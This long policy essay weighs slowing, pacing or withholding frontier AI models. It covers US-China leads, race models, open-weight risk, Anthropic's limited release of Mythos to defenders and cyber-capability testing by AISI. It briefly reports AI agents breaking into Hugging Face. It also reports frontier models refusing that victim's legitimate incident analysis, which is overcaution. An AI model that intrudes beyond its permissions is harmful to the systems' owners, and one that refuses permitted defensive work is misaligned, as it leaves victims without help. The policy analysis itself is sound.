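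All these estimates also compare released models. If an American company finishes a model and holds it back, the measured lead shrinks even though the lead in the laboratory does not. A smaller lead in released models matters if the race is for customers, but much less if it is for military power or for AI that improves itself.

A lead of four to eight months seems a fair summary.

### What would a 30-day review use up?

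Suppose American companies release three new models a year, each after a one-month review, and China's progress continues as before. The American lead shrinks by a month with every review if all work stops during it, but by only one month in total if companies train their next models in the meantime. The table shows the American lead in released models, in months. Negative numbers mean China is ahead.

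| Lead at the start, and what happens during review | After one review | After one year | After two years | After three years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 months, all work stops | 6 | 4 | 1 | −2 |
| 7 months, next model in training | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| 4 months, all work stops | 3 | 1 | −2 | −5 |
| 4 months, next model in training | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

If a company keeps training during a month-long review, the US lead in unreleased models doesn't change. The company may still lose some customers that month to Chinese open-weight models, which Axios reports are attracting more interest from American businesses. But a review of finished models can't by itself end the US lead if it has a firm deadline. An open-ended review might, and so might a rule that lets the government block training.

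Amodei's waiting period falls between these cases, because a company could keep working but couldn't use its newest model to do so. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026), from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, estimates the effect of applying a 60- to 90-day wait to every improvement from January 2027. AI would fully automate AI research about two months later than otherwise, and nearly all white-collar work 3.5 to 5 months later. If China kept its pace, a two-month delay would use up a quarter of an eight-month US lead, and a five-month delay would more than erase a four-month one.

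The length of a pause is a poor guide to how much it reduces the lead. In Eli Lifland's model, Anthropic's six-week postponement of pretraining delays dangerous capabilities by only two or three days because research continues, though he thinks this estimate is slightly too low. Anthropic's 14-day wait would cause a delay of about two to four weeks if it applied throughout the period of rapid self-improvement. These are medians from very uncertain forecasts, but they suggest that slowing research reduces the lead far more than delaying one training run.

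In *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, a 2025 post on Astral Codex Ten, the blogger Scott Alexander estimated the cost of safety rules. He put the annual budgets of METR and Apollo Research, two non-profits that test AI models, at $5 million and $15 million. He estimated that similar tests would cost a large company $25 million, at most a thousandth of his $25 billion to $75 billion estimate for training GPT-6. People at AI labs told him that complexity, staff and delay would make the true figure ten times higher, or about 1 per cent of the training cost, and he allowed another 1 per cent for future rules.

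Alexander thought that America had ten times China's computing power, so after these costs, equal to about 2 per cent of that power, it could still train a model about 9.8 times as large as China could. He equated the tenfold advantage with a lead of one to two years, so losing 2 per cent would shorten the lead by about three to six days. However, his figures mostly cover disclosure and testing laws such as California's SB 53. They don't cover licensing or pacing, which would slow developers mainly by making them wait.

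Strange Loop Canon's *Contra Scott on AI safety and the race with China* accepts most of Scott Alexander's points but not his conclusion. About 2,000 of Facebook's 80,000 employees work in its legal department, and the blog's author thinks they slow the company by far more than 2.5 per cent. Rules add meetings and sign-offs, deter some talented researchers, and tend to grow. This is a good reason not to measure the burden of regulation in dollars, but it is weaker evidence that the burden is large, since nobody knows how fast Facebook would move with fewer lawyers. The author thinks the importance of a delay depends on the future one expects. If AI soon improves itself and the race is close, a small loss of speed could be disastrous. Otherwise, six months might hardly matter.

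Alexander and his critic both take seriously the possibility that China will win with slightly worse models by using AI better, for instance in factories and drones. If so, restricting access could be the control that hurts America most, because it keeps the best models from the businesses that would use them.

### Would China keep its pace without American help?

The table above assumes that Chinese progress doesn't depend on American progress. tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026), in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, argue that the right question is how large the gap would be if America slowed down. China develops some of its capability itself and gets the rest from the United States, through smuggled chips, espionage, distillation and the help that American models give Chinese researchers.

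Distillation may be the most important of these. A company that sends a rival's model hundreds of thousands or millions of questions can skip much of the expensive training, according to the think tank CFR. The law professors Arbel and Tokson report in *The AI Race Isn't Real* (2026) that Anthropic has documented more than 16 million such exchanges by three Chinese companies, through roughly 24,000 fraudulent accounts. A release can also help rivals who copy nothing. When OpenAI released o1, its first reasoning model, in September 2024, competitors learned that the approach worked, and DeepSeek had its own reasoning model four months later.

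Suppose half of China's progress depends on America's, and American companies work at half speed for a year. They make six months' worth of progress. China makes nine months' worth, because only the half that depends on America slows. The American lead shrinks by three months, instead of the six it would shrink by if China's progress didn't depend on America's. I can't find a good estimate of the true share, and China could also keep up its pace for a while by copying existing American advances.

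Holding back a finished model has a different effect from slowing research. Rivals can't distil a model they can't access, so delaying release or restricting access could even lengthen the US lead, provided the company keeps out fraudulent accounts and protects the weights from theft.

Export controls on chips are the most direct way to keep the lead. Alexander cites projections by the Institute for Progress, a think tank, of the computing power each country would add in 2026. America would add 31 times as much as China without smuggling, about ten times as much with it, and about twice as much if it sold China its advanced chips freely. A rough calculation using his conversion of computing power into time suggests that going from ten times to twice would shorten the lead by 8 to 17 months, compared with a few days for safety tests. Alexander also points out that Sacks, who warns that regulation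 will lose the race, has worked to loosen the chip controls.

Some people who favour selling chips argue that sales would keep China dependent on American technology. Alexander thinks China would build its own chips anyway. *A Costly Illusion of Control*, a 2025 essay in The Cairo Review, raises more serious objections. It attributes hundreds of billions of dollars in costs to the chip industry and Chinese restrictions on rare earths to the export controls, and notes that DeepSeek built advanced models despite them. Alexander replies that Chinese companies trained those models mostly on American chips they had stockpiled or smuggled. The essay's warning about Taiwan is harder to answer. If Beijing believed that American companies were about to win with chips made in Taiwan, it might act against Taiwan when it otherwise would not.

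### Would China slow down too?

Beijing rejected Amodei's plan about as quickly as Trump did. Foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said that "fearmongering, confrontation and malicious competition" would only disrupt the global governance of AI, according to TechRadar's *Pacing The Frontier*. Amodei had made refusal easy by also calling for democracies to keep the largest possible lead. Lian Jye Su, an analyst at the research group Omdia, said in The News International's *Does China agrees with US AI safety fears?* (2026) that China was "definitely not receptive" to a pause shaped by American firms.

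Senior Chinese advisers took a similar position at a forum in Hong Kong on 2 December, which Kanchwala (2026) describes in *Chinese Leaders Reject Calls From Anthropic & OpenAI To Slow Down*. "Development is paramount," said Gao Wen, who sits on a national advisory committee on AI, but he would accept restrictions on systems that could exceed their design limits or rewrite their own goals. Gong Ke, who heads a Chinese institute for AI strategy, wanted evidence and markets to set the pace rather than powerful people with vested interests. He also called for mandatory incident reporting and praised civil aviation, which has strict safety rules and still innovates. Xue Lan of Tsinghua University warned that companies may not know in advance when a model will cross the limits they have set for it. Gao and Gong oppose a general slowdown, but the measures they would accept overlap with several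 of the milder American proposals.

China already controls release in some ways. Its security assessment delayed Baidu's ERNIE Bot, and it has kept a register of algorithms since 2022. In September 2026 Beijing published the third version of its AI safety framework, which covers autonomous agents, loss of control and recursive self-improvement. Officials have announced plans for a law on the whole life cycle of AI.

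China has been catching up with the United States while requiring approval before AI models are released, which weakens the claim that a country with such a requirement must fall behind. However, China's approval process consists mostly of quick checks on content.

Chinese companies have recently become more careful too. Thorbecke (2026), in *The AI arms race has a new front*, reports that Tencent published an 81-page safety document with outside evaluations, that Zhipu released the weights of a model in stages, and that Moonshot reduced the hacking abilities of Kimi K3's successor. But an analysis she cites found published safety reports for only 3.6 per cent of 857 model releases since 2021, and K3's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting cyberattacks when the British and American testers asked.

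After their September summit, Trump and Xi Jinping announced a dialogue on AI risks and a system for reporting incidents, but the status of both is unclear. After they met again in November, Trump said that they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details. So China probably won't join a slowdown soon. That is a strong argument against a unilateral pause or long pacing, but a very weak one against testing, which both countries can do without an agreement.

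### Why competitors skimp on safety

Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman built a simple model of such a race in *Racing to the Precipice* (2013). Each team has some capability and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest capability minus *s* finishes first. Its AI then causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*, in which case everybody gets nothing. Otherwise, the winner gets 1 and the loser gets 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity. When *e* is 0, a team doesn't mind losing, and when *e* is 1, it minds a rival's safe victory as much as a disaster.

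Take two teams that know each other's capability, with the leader ahead by *Δ*. If the leader chooses *s*, the follower can win only by choosing a safety level just below *s* − *Δ*, which is then also its expected payoff. If it lets the leader win, it expects *s*(1 − *e*). It will therefore cut corners to win whenever

*s* − *Δ* > *s*(1 − *e*), which means *s* > *Δ*/*e*.

So the safest level at which the leader can still win is *Δ*/*e*, capped at 1. The table gives the resulting chance of disaster.

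| Leader's advantage *Δ* | Enmity 0.25 | Enmity 0.5 | Enmity 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 60% | 80% | 90% |
| 0.25 | 0% | 50% | 75% |
| 0.5 | 0% | 0% | 50% |

These percentages illustrate how the closeness of the race and the enmity between rivals jointly affect the danger, but they aren't forecasts. Opponents of a slowdown can cite the model because a shorter lead leaves less room for caution. But the model also implies that a lead makes the world safer only if the leader uses it to improve safety. In the model, halving the enmity helps exactly as much as doubling the lead, so telling both countries that the winner takes everything makes the race more dangerous.

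Armstrong and his colleagues also found that more teams can increase the danger, and that teams take more risks when they know more about one another's capabilities. The second finding weakens the case that openness would make the race safer, although sharing information about safety measures might have a different effect from sharing benchmark scores.

### How bad would second place be?

The model assumes that the race has a finish line, but Yonathan Arbel and Matthew Tokson deny that AI has one. A country that gets a new capability first has an advantage only until its rival copies it, which in AI may take months. Even with a large military lead, the United States might not be able to disable China's nuclear weapons, many of which are not on any network. Businesses can switch between AI models easily, so a lead of a few months doesn't secure a market permanently. Arbel and Tokson still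 think an American lead is worth having, but they would weigh it against other goals, as governments do with medicines and cars.

The best objection to this is recursive self-improvement. If AI speeds up AI research, a six-month lead could grow until the follower cannot catch up. Arbel and Tokson expect diminishing returns and shortages of hardware and electricity to prevent that. I am less confident of this than they were in May, because METR found that progress at Anthropic has roughly doubled in speed. Still, a doubling is far from a lead that can't be closed.

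Suppose a catastrophe would be ten times as bad as China taking the lead. A restriction that lowers the chance of catastrophe by one percentage point is then worth having if it raises the chance of a Chinese lead by less than ten points. But if a leading Chinese developer would be more careless than an American one, the restriction could raise the overall chance of catastrophe.

Many opponents of a slowdown argue both that AI is not dangerous enough to justify one and that coming second to China would be a calamity. These views are consistent if AI will decide military power and its makers will keep control of it. But someone who expects AI to be a normal technology can't also treat second place as the end of American freedom. Strange Loop Canon says that losing in a world of ordinary AI "means we're Europe".

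The AI Futures Project accepts that the lead is short and draws the opposite conclusion from Sacks. Lifland thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. No American lead could cover that, and a lead of four to eight months wouldn't cover even the one or two years that Amodei hopes for. Lifland would therefore pause AI research as soon as possible, to buy time and to show China that America is serious, and then try hard to negotiate an international slowdown. He would resume only if China seemed determined to race regardless, and then as slowly as possible without losing, while trying to slow China down.

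The effect of a US pause would depend largely on how China interpreted it. The United States would give up part of its lead before China had promised anything, and the Chinese government, which took Amodei's essay as "fearmongering", might see the pause as a trick or an opportunity. A short pause with a fixed end date would limit the loss. American companies would also need protection from antitrust law to agree on a pause among themselves, and Amodei has asked Washington to provide it.

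## Does withholding a model keep it from attackers, and what does it cost defenders?

If an American company withholds a new model, criminals can wait until someone else, in China or elsewhere, publishes an equally good one. Meanwhile, hospitals and water companies can't use the withheld model to find weak points in their own systems. Opponents of restricted access therefore argue that withholding a model hardly slows attackers down and leaves defenders worse equipped.

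The claim that withholding a model doesn't keep attackers from getting similar capabilities is in tension with the claim that it hurts defenders. If anyone can download an equally good model, defenders can too, and they lose little when the first one is withheld. Both claims hold only if attackers find substitutes more easily than defenders do. That can be true, because a criminal can use stolen weights or a fraudulent account while a hospital has to respect licences, privacy rules and a budget, but it isn't true of every model or attacker.

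### What does a release add?

Marginal risk, the harm a release adds to what people could already do, is harder to measure than it sounds. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) proposed a six-step procedure for assessing it. The procedure could be applied, for example, to the risk that criminals use a new open-weight model to break into hospital networks and demand a ransom.

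1. Identify the threat, meaning who would misuse the model and for what. Here it is extortion by criminal gangs, not espionage by a state.
2. Estimate the risk that exists without the new model. Gangs already extort hospitals, using older tools, hired specialists and models that are already public.
3. List the existing defences, such as software updates, backups and staff who watch the network.
4. Look for evidence of added risk. A good experiment compares people who have the new model with people who have the best existing tools, not with people who have nothing.
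5. Ask how easily society can defend itself against the addition. The hospital's software suppliers can use the same model to find flaws first, but hospitals are often slow to install updates.
6. State the assumptions and uncertainties, for example about how quickly gangs learn to use new tools.

Kapoor and his colleagues concluded that existing research was too thin to establish the marginal risk of open models. They judged that risk to be low at the time for automated searches for software flaws. The same six steps can give a different answer two years later, because models have become much better at finding such flaws. Two closed models from April 2026, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, showed some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) had seen since it began testing.

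The fourth step depends on the choice of baseline, which people can disagree about. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) describes OpenAI's tests of its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b before its release in August 2025. On practical questions about biological risks, the model scored only 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's best closed model, and other companies' open models did about as well. The release therefore added little compared with those open models, but a lot compared with a world without any of them.

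If every developer compares the risk of a release only with that of the one before, small increases can add up unnoticed. Six releases that each raise the risk by 5 per cent raise it by 34 per cent together. Marginal risk is the right measure for deciding whether to release a single model, but somebody also has to track the total risk.

James Zhang complains that developers rarely specify which attacker they have in mind. A model may add nothing to what a state's hackers can do but a great deal to what a teenager can.

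### How soon does a substitute appear?

Open-weight models trailed closed models in general ability by an average of only four months in early 2026, up from about three in October 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*. The lag is longer for hacking. Lee and Barry (2026), in *Open-weight models trail closed models in cyber capabilities by 6–7 months*, found that GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, scored as well as closed models had six to seven months earlier.

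AISI's July estimate of a four-to-seven-month lag combines results from two kinds of test. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that GLM-5.2, released in June, matched closed models from February on short tasks that each test a particular skill. But in a simulated 32-step attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours, it got only as far as a model from the previous November. AISI treats the second comparison as weaker evidence because it has fewer such simulations. The simulated network also had nobody defending it, so the result tells us less about well-defended systems than about neglected ones.

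Substitutes are also cheap. A long run of that simulation cost about $85 with the closed models and an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2, at advertised prices.

Six months is an average for the best open model, but a particular attacker may wait much less or much longer. A spy agency might steal a model the same week the company finishes it. A petty criminal may be unable to use a very large model even when the weights are free, because running it takes a lot of hardware.

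### Who has to wait?

*Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) turns that observation into a mathematical model with three groups. Sophisticated attackers, such as state agencies or organised criminal groups, can steal weights, distil a rival's model, buy access through a middleman or use a foreign release. Opportunistic attackers mostly use whatever is easy to get. Defenders are the many organisations and volunteers who each protect different systems.

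The developer has already built the model and chooses among four policies:

- Keep it on its own servers and control who uses it.
- Give it to selected defenders first and publish the weights later.
- Publish the weights with safeguards, which experts can remove but which put off casual misuse.
- Publish the weights with hardly any restrictions.

If the developer withholds the model, sophisticated attackers and defenders each find an adequate substitute after a random time. A group with rate *λ* waits 1/*λ* years on average, and its chance of having a substitute within *t* years is

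1 − e^(−*λt*).

Daniel Commey's baseline rates are 0.95 for sophisticated attackers and 0.70 for defenders, which correspond to average waits of about 1.05 and 1.43 years. He chose these values for illustration and did not estimate them from data.

His first result is that withholding gives sophisticated attackers more time with the capability than defenders exactly when their rate is higher. His second is about what publication adds. After *t* years, it has raised a group's expected capability by

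*q* × e^(−*λt*),

where *q* is how useful the model is to that group. The slower a group is at finding substitutes, the more it gains. With his baseline rates and a model that is equally useful to everybody, the position after one year is as follows.

| Group | Has the capability if the developer withholds | If it publishes | Gain from publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sophisticated attackers | 61% | 100% | 39 points |
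| Defenders | 50% | 100% | 50 points |
| Opportunistic attackers | About 0% | 100% | About 100 points |

Releasing the model closes the 11-point gap between sophisticated attackers and defenders, which supports the case against restriction. But it also gives the capability to many more attackers, including nearly all the opportunistic ones, so it can make the world more dangerous even though defenders are no longer as far behind.

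The result also reverses if defenders find substitutes faster than attackers do. In one of Commey's examples, where the rates are 0.2 for attackers and 1.5 for defenders, publication adds 3.7 times as much to the attackers' capability as to the defenders'.

His third result is a threshold. Suppose first that sophisticated attackers could never find a substitute. Let *θ* be society's net loss from publication in that case, as a fraction of all the harm these attackers would do with the model. With a discount rate *ρ*, publication is better than control once the attackers' rate exceeds

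*λ** = *ρθ* / (1 − *θ*).

At Commey's discount rate of 0.35 a year, publication is the better choice at a *θ* of 0.5 if attackers would wait less than 2.9 years on average. At a *θ* of 0.9, the limit is less than four months. If opportunistic misuse or the permanence of the release is bad enough to push *θ* to 1 or more, publication isn't justified however fast substitution is. The threshold generally falls as scattered defenders use the model more effectively.

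Commey also used a computer model to compare the four policies under 2,048 combinations of assumptions. Open weights with safeguards came out best in 43.6 per cent of them, defenders first in 31.3 per cent, permanent control in 18.3 per cent and nearly unrestricted weights in 6.8 per cent. These figures are shares of the combinations tested, not probabilities that each policy is best. When he let the assumptions vary more widely, the share for permanent control rose to 32.3 per cent, and when he narrowed them it fell to 7.7 per cent. The model is useful for identifying what people disagree about, but it can't settle whether to publish a real system, because nobody has measured most of the quantities it needs.

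### When the answer changes

A smaller example isolates one of those quantities, the share of attackers who already have a substitute. Suppose 1,000 attackers would each do $1 million of damage with a model of a certain ability. If the developer releases the model to everybody, all the attackers have it, but so do defenders, who prevent 30 per cent of the damage. If only vetted defenders get it, they prevent 20 per cent, and attackers without a substitute do no damage. Assume for now that defenders can't get a substitute.

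| Attackers with a substitute | Damage if withheld from everyone | If only vetted defenders have access | If released to all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | $200 million | $160 million | $700 million |
| 50% | $500 million | $400 million | $700 million |
| 70% | $700 million | $560 million | $700 million |
| 90% | $900 million | $720 million | $700 million |

General release beats complete secrecy once more than 70 per cent of attackers have a substitute, but it beats vetted access only once more than 87.5 per cent do. Much of the argument for openness is therefore an argument against complete secrecy, which few people propose.

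The percentages should be weighted by damage. If a tenth of attackers do 90 per cent of the harm and already have their own tools, the weighted share with tools is 90 per cent, even though most attackers have none.

If defenders in the example can use the same substitute as attackers, they prevent 30 per cent of the damage whether or not the developer releases its model, and withholding is never worse than release. So opponents of restriction have to explain what stops defenders from using the substitute.

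US law might stop defenders from using Chinese open-weight models. On 20 November 2026 the Republican chairs of two House committees published a report on American companies adopting these models. The Record's *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (2026) gives Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor as examples. Companies like the models because they are cheap, easy to customise and good. The chairs see a security risk and warn that removing the models later would take years. They want to bar them from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and they want America to build up its own open models. If Congress barred the Chinese models without supporting American open ones, a power company that Anthropic hadn't approved could face attackers using a Chinese model that it wasn't allowed to use itself.

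### Who got Mythos, and why

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 but did not release it to the public. It is a general-purpose model whose skill at finding software flaws came from its general skill at understanding and changing code. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* describes how the company instead gave access to launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, Cisco, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and to over 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in usage credits and $4 million in donations to open-source security groups.

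Anthropic said it was withholding the model to give defenders a head start. Willison (2026), a programmer who blogs about AI, quotes the company's warning at the launch that "it will not be long before such capabilities proliferate". Anthropic and its critics therefore both argue from the premise that the capability will spread soon, but they disagree about whether a short delay is worth having.

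In June, Anthropic expanded Project Glasswing to about 150 new organisations in more than 15 countries, among them suppliers of power, water and healthcare. Anthropic wrote in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) that a successful attack on the code of any of these organisations could be catastrophic, and that for most of them, it could affect more than 100 million people. The company expected many rivals to have similar models within 6 to 12 months, and estimated that "hundreds of thousands" of organisations, researchers and maintainers would eventually need the most advanced tools. If that means at least 200,000, the roughly 200 with access were at most one in a thousand of those who would need them.

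Anthropic later widened access by building a second line of models, Claude Fable, for general release. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* explains that Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 are the same underlying model, but Fable has safeguards that block or limit its performance in risky areas. Anthropic also lets security teams and biologists apply for Mythos 5.2 through verification programmes. Mythos 5.2 costs about a third as much to use as Mythos Preview did in April.

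### What the defenders achieved

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), a progress report of 22 May, gives early results. About 50 partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws in their software. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in Firefox 150, over ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with an older Claude model. Palo Alto Networks' latest release included more than five times as many fixes as usual.

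Open-source software went much more slowly. Anthropic had used Mythos to scan more than 1,000 projects, many of which depend on volunteers.

| Open-source flaws of high or critical severity, by 22 May | Number |
|---|---|
| Flagged by Mythos | 6,202 |
| Checked by security researchers | 1,752 |
| Confirmed as real flaws | 1,587 |
| Confirmed as high or critical | 1,094 |
| Reported to maintainers | 530 |
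| Patched | 75 |

(The 530 include 175 flaws that Anthropic passed on without further checks, because maintainers had asked for them directly.)

In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security expert Bruce Schneier objected that almost none of the flaws had been patched and that Anthropic was asking people to trust figures it wouldn't explain in detail. He also denied that Mythos was better than other models at finding flaws. Anthropic had already explained why so few flaws were patched. It said that it was early in the 90 days the industry usually allows before a flaw is published, that its count probably missed some patches, and that maintainers were overloaded. Some had asked it to report flaws more slowly. It withheld details because they could help attackers before users had updated.

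These are good reasons, but the overload is a problem for the idea of a head start. At a rate of 75 patches in about six weeks, fixing the nearly 3,900 flaws that Anthropic expected to be real and serious would take about six years. The pace was bound to rise as the 90 days ran out, but it would have had to rise about tenfold to fix them all before the end of 2026.

Business customers also used a public model, Claude Opus 4.7, to patch over 2,100 flaws in the three weeks after Anthropic launched a security tool for them. The numbers aren't directly comparable, because these companies were fixing their own code and Anthropic doesn't give the severity of the flaws. But they suggest that defenders lacked people to check and install repairs more than they lacked access to the best model.

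If Schneier is right that public models could find flaws as well as Mythos, then withholding Mythos was pointless, but the excluded defenders also lost very little. Mozilla's experience is evidence that he understates the difference between Mythos and public models, at least the Claude models available before April.

### The defenders who were left out

ORF Middle East, the Dubai arm of an Indian think tank, objects that only a few hundred approved organisations have access, "on lists that cannot anticipate who will be attacked next". It argues that the restrictions have made China the source of the most advanced open models without curbing attacks, and that most states and businesses may have no realistic choice for now but to build their defences on open models.

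The objection about countries is reasonable, because a small country's tax office may run software that few others use. Microsoft's or Google's repairs won't protect that software, and an attack on it would affect far fewer than 100 million people. Even approved users can lose access for political reasons. When the US government used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw Mythos 5 in June, defenders lost the model too. After the government lifted the controls, Anthropic announced that it had restored access for "a set of US organizations".

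Hugging Face, which OpenAI's agents broke into in July, is the best example of a defender that needed AI. Its staff wanted help reconstructing what the intruders had done from more than 17,000 recorded events. According to Commey, they first tried frontier models through commercial interfaces, but the models refused because the records contained real attack code, which the safeguards misclassified as a hacking attempt. Hugging Face then finished the work with GLM-5.2, the Chinese open-weight model, on its own computers, which also kept the evidence inside the company.

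So the safeguards stopped the victim from using these models for its defence. The case doesn't show how often this happens, and Hugging Face never named the models that refused. Releasing more models would not have prevented the attack either, since an internal research model that OpenAI had not released at all was mainly responsible.

Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, argues that systems that stop one attack can fend off millions more. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* also quotes Henry Papadatos of the non-profit SaferAI, who thinks this is overstated. He says a criminal gang can change its tactics in a week, faster than a hospital can. Hugging Face is an AI company with unusually skilled staff, so its success is weak evidence of what a hospital would do with the same model.

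Open weights have other advantages over an approved account. An organisation can adapt the model to its own language or equipment, run it without an internet connection, and rely on it not to change or disappear. Mythos users, by contrast, must by default let Anthropic keep their prompts and answers for 30 days for safety monitoring. Some safety research also requires access to the weights.

### When comparable models arrived

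GPT-5.5, a closed rival to Mythos Preview, appeared almost at once; AISI dates both models to April. Ho (2026), in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?*, discusses the sceptics' point that the two were on a par on a range of hacking benchmarks. However, OpenAI could monitor GPT-5.5 and ban users, so it gave criminals a worse substitute for Mythos Preview than a downloaded model would have.

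Open models took longer to catch up. According to Aspen Digital, the security company XBOW judged that GLM-5.2 was not a second Mythos, but would have counted as one six months earlier. Kimi K3, whose weights were released in July, was also much worse at hacking than the newest closed models.

Its successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, came out in October, and Moonshot released the weights in November. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) found that it matched Anthropic's Mythos 5, released in June, on three new simulated networks with stronger defences. No open model had done that before. The open weights arrived about five months after Mythos 5 and seven months after Mythos Preview, near the early end of Anthropic's forecast of 6 to 12 months.

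Moonshot had tried to prevent this by removing hacking data before it published the weights, according to *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026). The model might have been even better at hacking if Moonshot had kept that data, but AISI's result suggests that a developer can't easily remove a dangerous skill that comes with being good at code.

In June, the cybersecurity writer Tom Uren argued in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (2026) that policy should prepare for a world where everyone has a model like Mythos 5 on a desktop computer. He called keeping dangerous models from bad actors "an unwinnable battle" and wanted governments to concentrate on tightening security. He thinks safeguards can't solve the problem because legitimate security work and crime look the same if you don't know the user's intent.

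Events have largely supported Uren's forecast, though not yet the part about the desktop. Moonshot recommends at least 64 AI chips to run the original Kimi K3, as Commey notes. Most petty criminals and small hospitals would have to rent that much computing power. But Uren goes too far in concluding that the debate is moot, because a delay can still be useful if people fix enough security flaws before attackers get the model.

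Closed models have also improved. *UK's Hardest AI Hacking Test Doesn't Survive Its First Round* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 and GPT-6.2 Astra have beaten the hardest simulated network AISI has built. Neither Mythos 5 nor Kimi K3.1 Pro completed AISI's hardest network. Defenders with access to the best closed models therefore still have better tools than attackers who rely on open weights, and open-weight models have to catch up again each time a new closed model comes out.

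### Are a few months enough?

Commey's model has a formula for this too. Suppose selected defenders get a model at once and the public gets it after *τ* years. If defenders put their protection in place at rate *μ* and attackers find a substitute at rate *λ*, the chance that the defenders are ready before both the attackers and the public have the model is

*μ*/(*μ* + *λ*) × (1 − e^(−(*μ* + *λ*)*τ*)).

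For a head start of six months, this gives:

| Average time defenders need | Attackers find a substitute in 6 months on average | In 1 month on average |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 86% | 50% |
| 3 months | 63% | 25% |
| 6 months | 43% | 14% |
| 12 months | 26% | 8% |

Maintainers took two weeks on average to patch a serious flaw that Mythos had found. A company that repairs and distributes software that quickly, and faces only ordinary criminals who have to wait for open weights, belongs in the top left of the table, where a few months are usually enough. Mozilla, which can send updates directly to its users, is probably one such company. A hospital with ten-year-old equipment belongs near the bottom, and so does any defender facing a state that already has a comparable model.

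A fix also has to reach users quickly. Epoch AI reported in October that GLM-5.3 could exploit flaws in Firefox after Mozilla had published the fixes but before users received the update. So a head start that produces thousands of fixes could even help attackers if it doesn't also speed up installation.

Defenders without access still benefit when others get it first, though they tend to leave this out of their complaints. When Apple or Microsoft fixes a flaw, every customer who installs the update is safer, including customers in countries with no approved organisation. That is a good reason to give the makers of widely used software access first. Early access for these companies doesn't help with software that an organisation wrote for itself.

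The other main reply to the critics is that publishing weights, unlike withholding them, can't be undone. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, accept this although some of them work for Z.ai, which publishes the weights of its GLM models. They argue that developers should set stricter limits on dangerous capabilities for open models than for closed ones, because a developer can't monitor misuse of copies that others hold or patch them. They also think openness has substantial benefits, including for defenders.

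Permanence is a strong reason not to be the first to publish a dangerous capability, but a much weaker one once somebody else has published it, because attackers will keep the other model whatever the second developer does. Anthropic would have added much less risk by publishing Mythos Preview after November than in April, though perhaps still some, since some attackers might find it easier to use than Kimi. This argument doesn't extend to Mythos 5.2, which is more capable.

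Vetted access could also be much better than it was during the attack on Hugging Face. Hugging Face recommended that hosted models keep their safeguards and that defenders have an approved model ready on their own computers for emergencies. Commey suggests that providers could offer identified responders an emergency mode that limits access to one case and records everything they do.

The risk of a leak grows with the number of organisations given access. If each approved organisation has a one-in-a-thousand chance per year of letting an attacker in, 200 organisations have an 18 per cent chance of at least one leak a year, and with 10,000 a leak is almost certain. The company can cut off a stolen account once it notices the theft, but nobody can cut off access to a model file that has been downloaded.

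## Is safety learned faster by releasing models or by holding them back?

People who want to hold a model back usually hope that its developer will use the time to make it safer. Some opponents reply that holding models back makes AI more dangerous, for three reasons. Developers discover many of a model's faults only when people use it. A pause lets unused resources pile up, so progress may jump when the pause ends. And if companies keep building models that they don't release, the public no longer knows what the best models can do.

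Someone who puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 10 per cent could still make all three arguments, because none of them depends on AI being harmless.

### OpenAI's case for learning from use

OpenAI uses the term "iterative deployment" for learning from early releases. In *AI pause will likely backfire* (2023), the AI researcher Nora Belrose quotes OpenAI's Sam Altman on alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what people want. Altman said the only way he knew to solve it was "iterating our way through it, learning early".

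OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment*, from early 2025, contains the fullest statement of the argument that releasing models teaches safety faster. OpenAI says it was cautious with GPT-2 because it then expected AI to change the world in a single leap. It now expected a series of steadily more useful systems, with developers learning from each one how to make the next one safe. Real use would show how people misuse a model and where its safeguards fail, and society would have time to adapt to each small improvement.

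Nolan (2025) reports several objections in *OpenAI's ex-policy lead accuses the company of 'rewriting' its AI safety history*. Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, replied that the staged release of GPT-2 was itself iterative deployment and had nothing to do with expecting a leap. He feared that OpenAI was setting up a burden of proof under which it would "just keep shipping" unless somebody had overwhelming evidence of imminent danger. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute said that gradual releases could expose the public to harmful behaviour before developers had fully dealt with it.

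Brundage's point about GPT-2 matters for the whole argument because, if developers learn from use, they can also learn from a staged release, where each stage has users. The case for iterative deployment is therefore a good objection to keeping a model from everyone for a long time, but it gives little reason to oppose letting a thousand people use the model before a hundred million do.

Robert Trager, who co-directs an AI governance centre at Oxford, told Nolan that the approach works best when a developer releases often and changes little each time. Whether a delay makes the changes bigger depends on the kind of delay. Suppose a company's models improve by one unit a month and it finishes a new one every three months.

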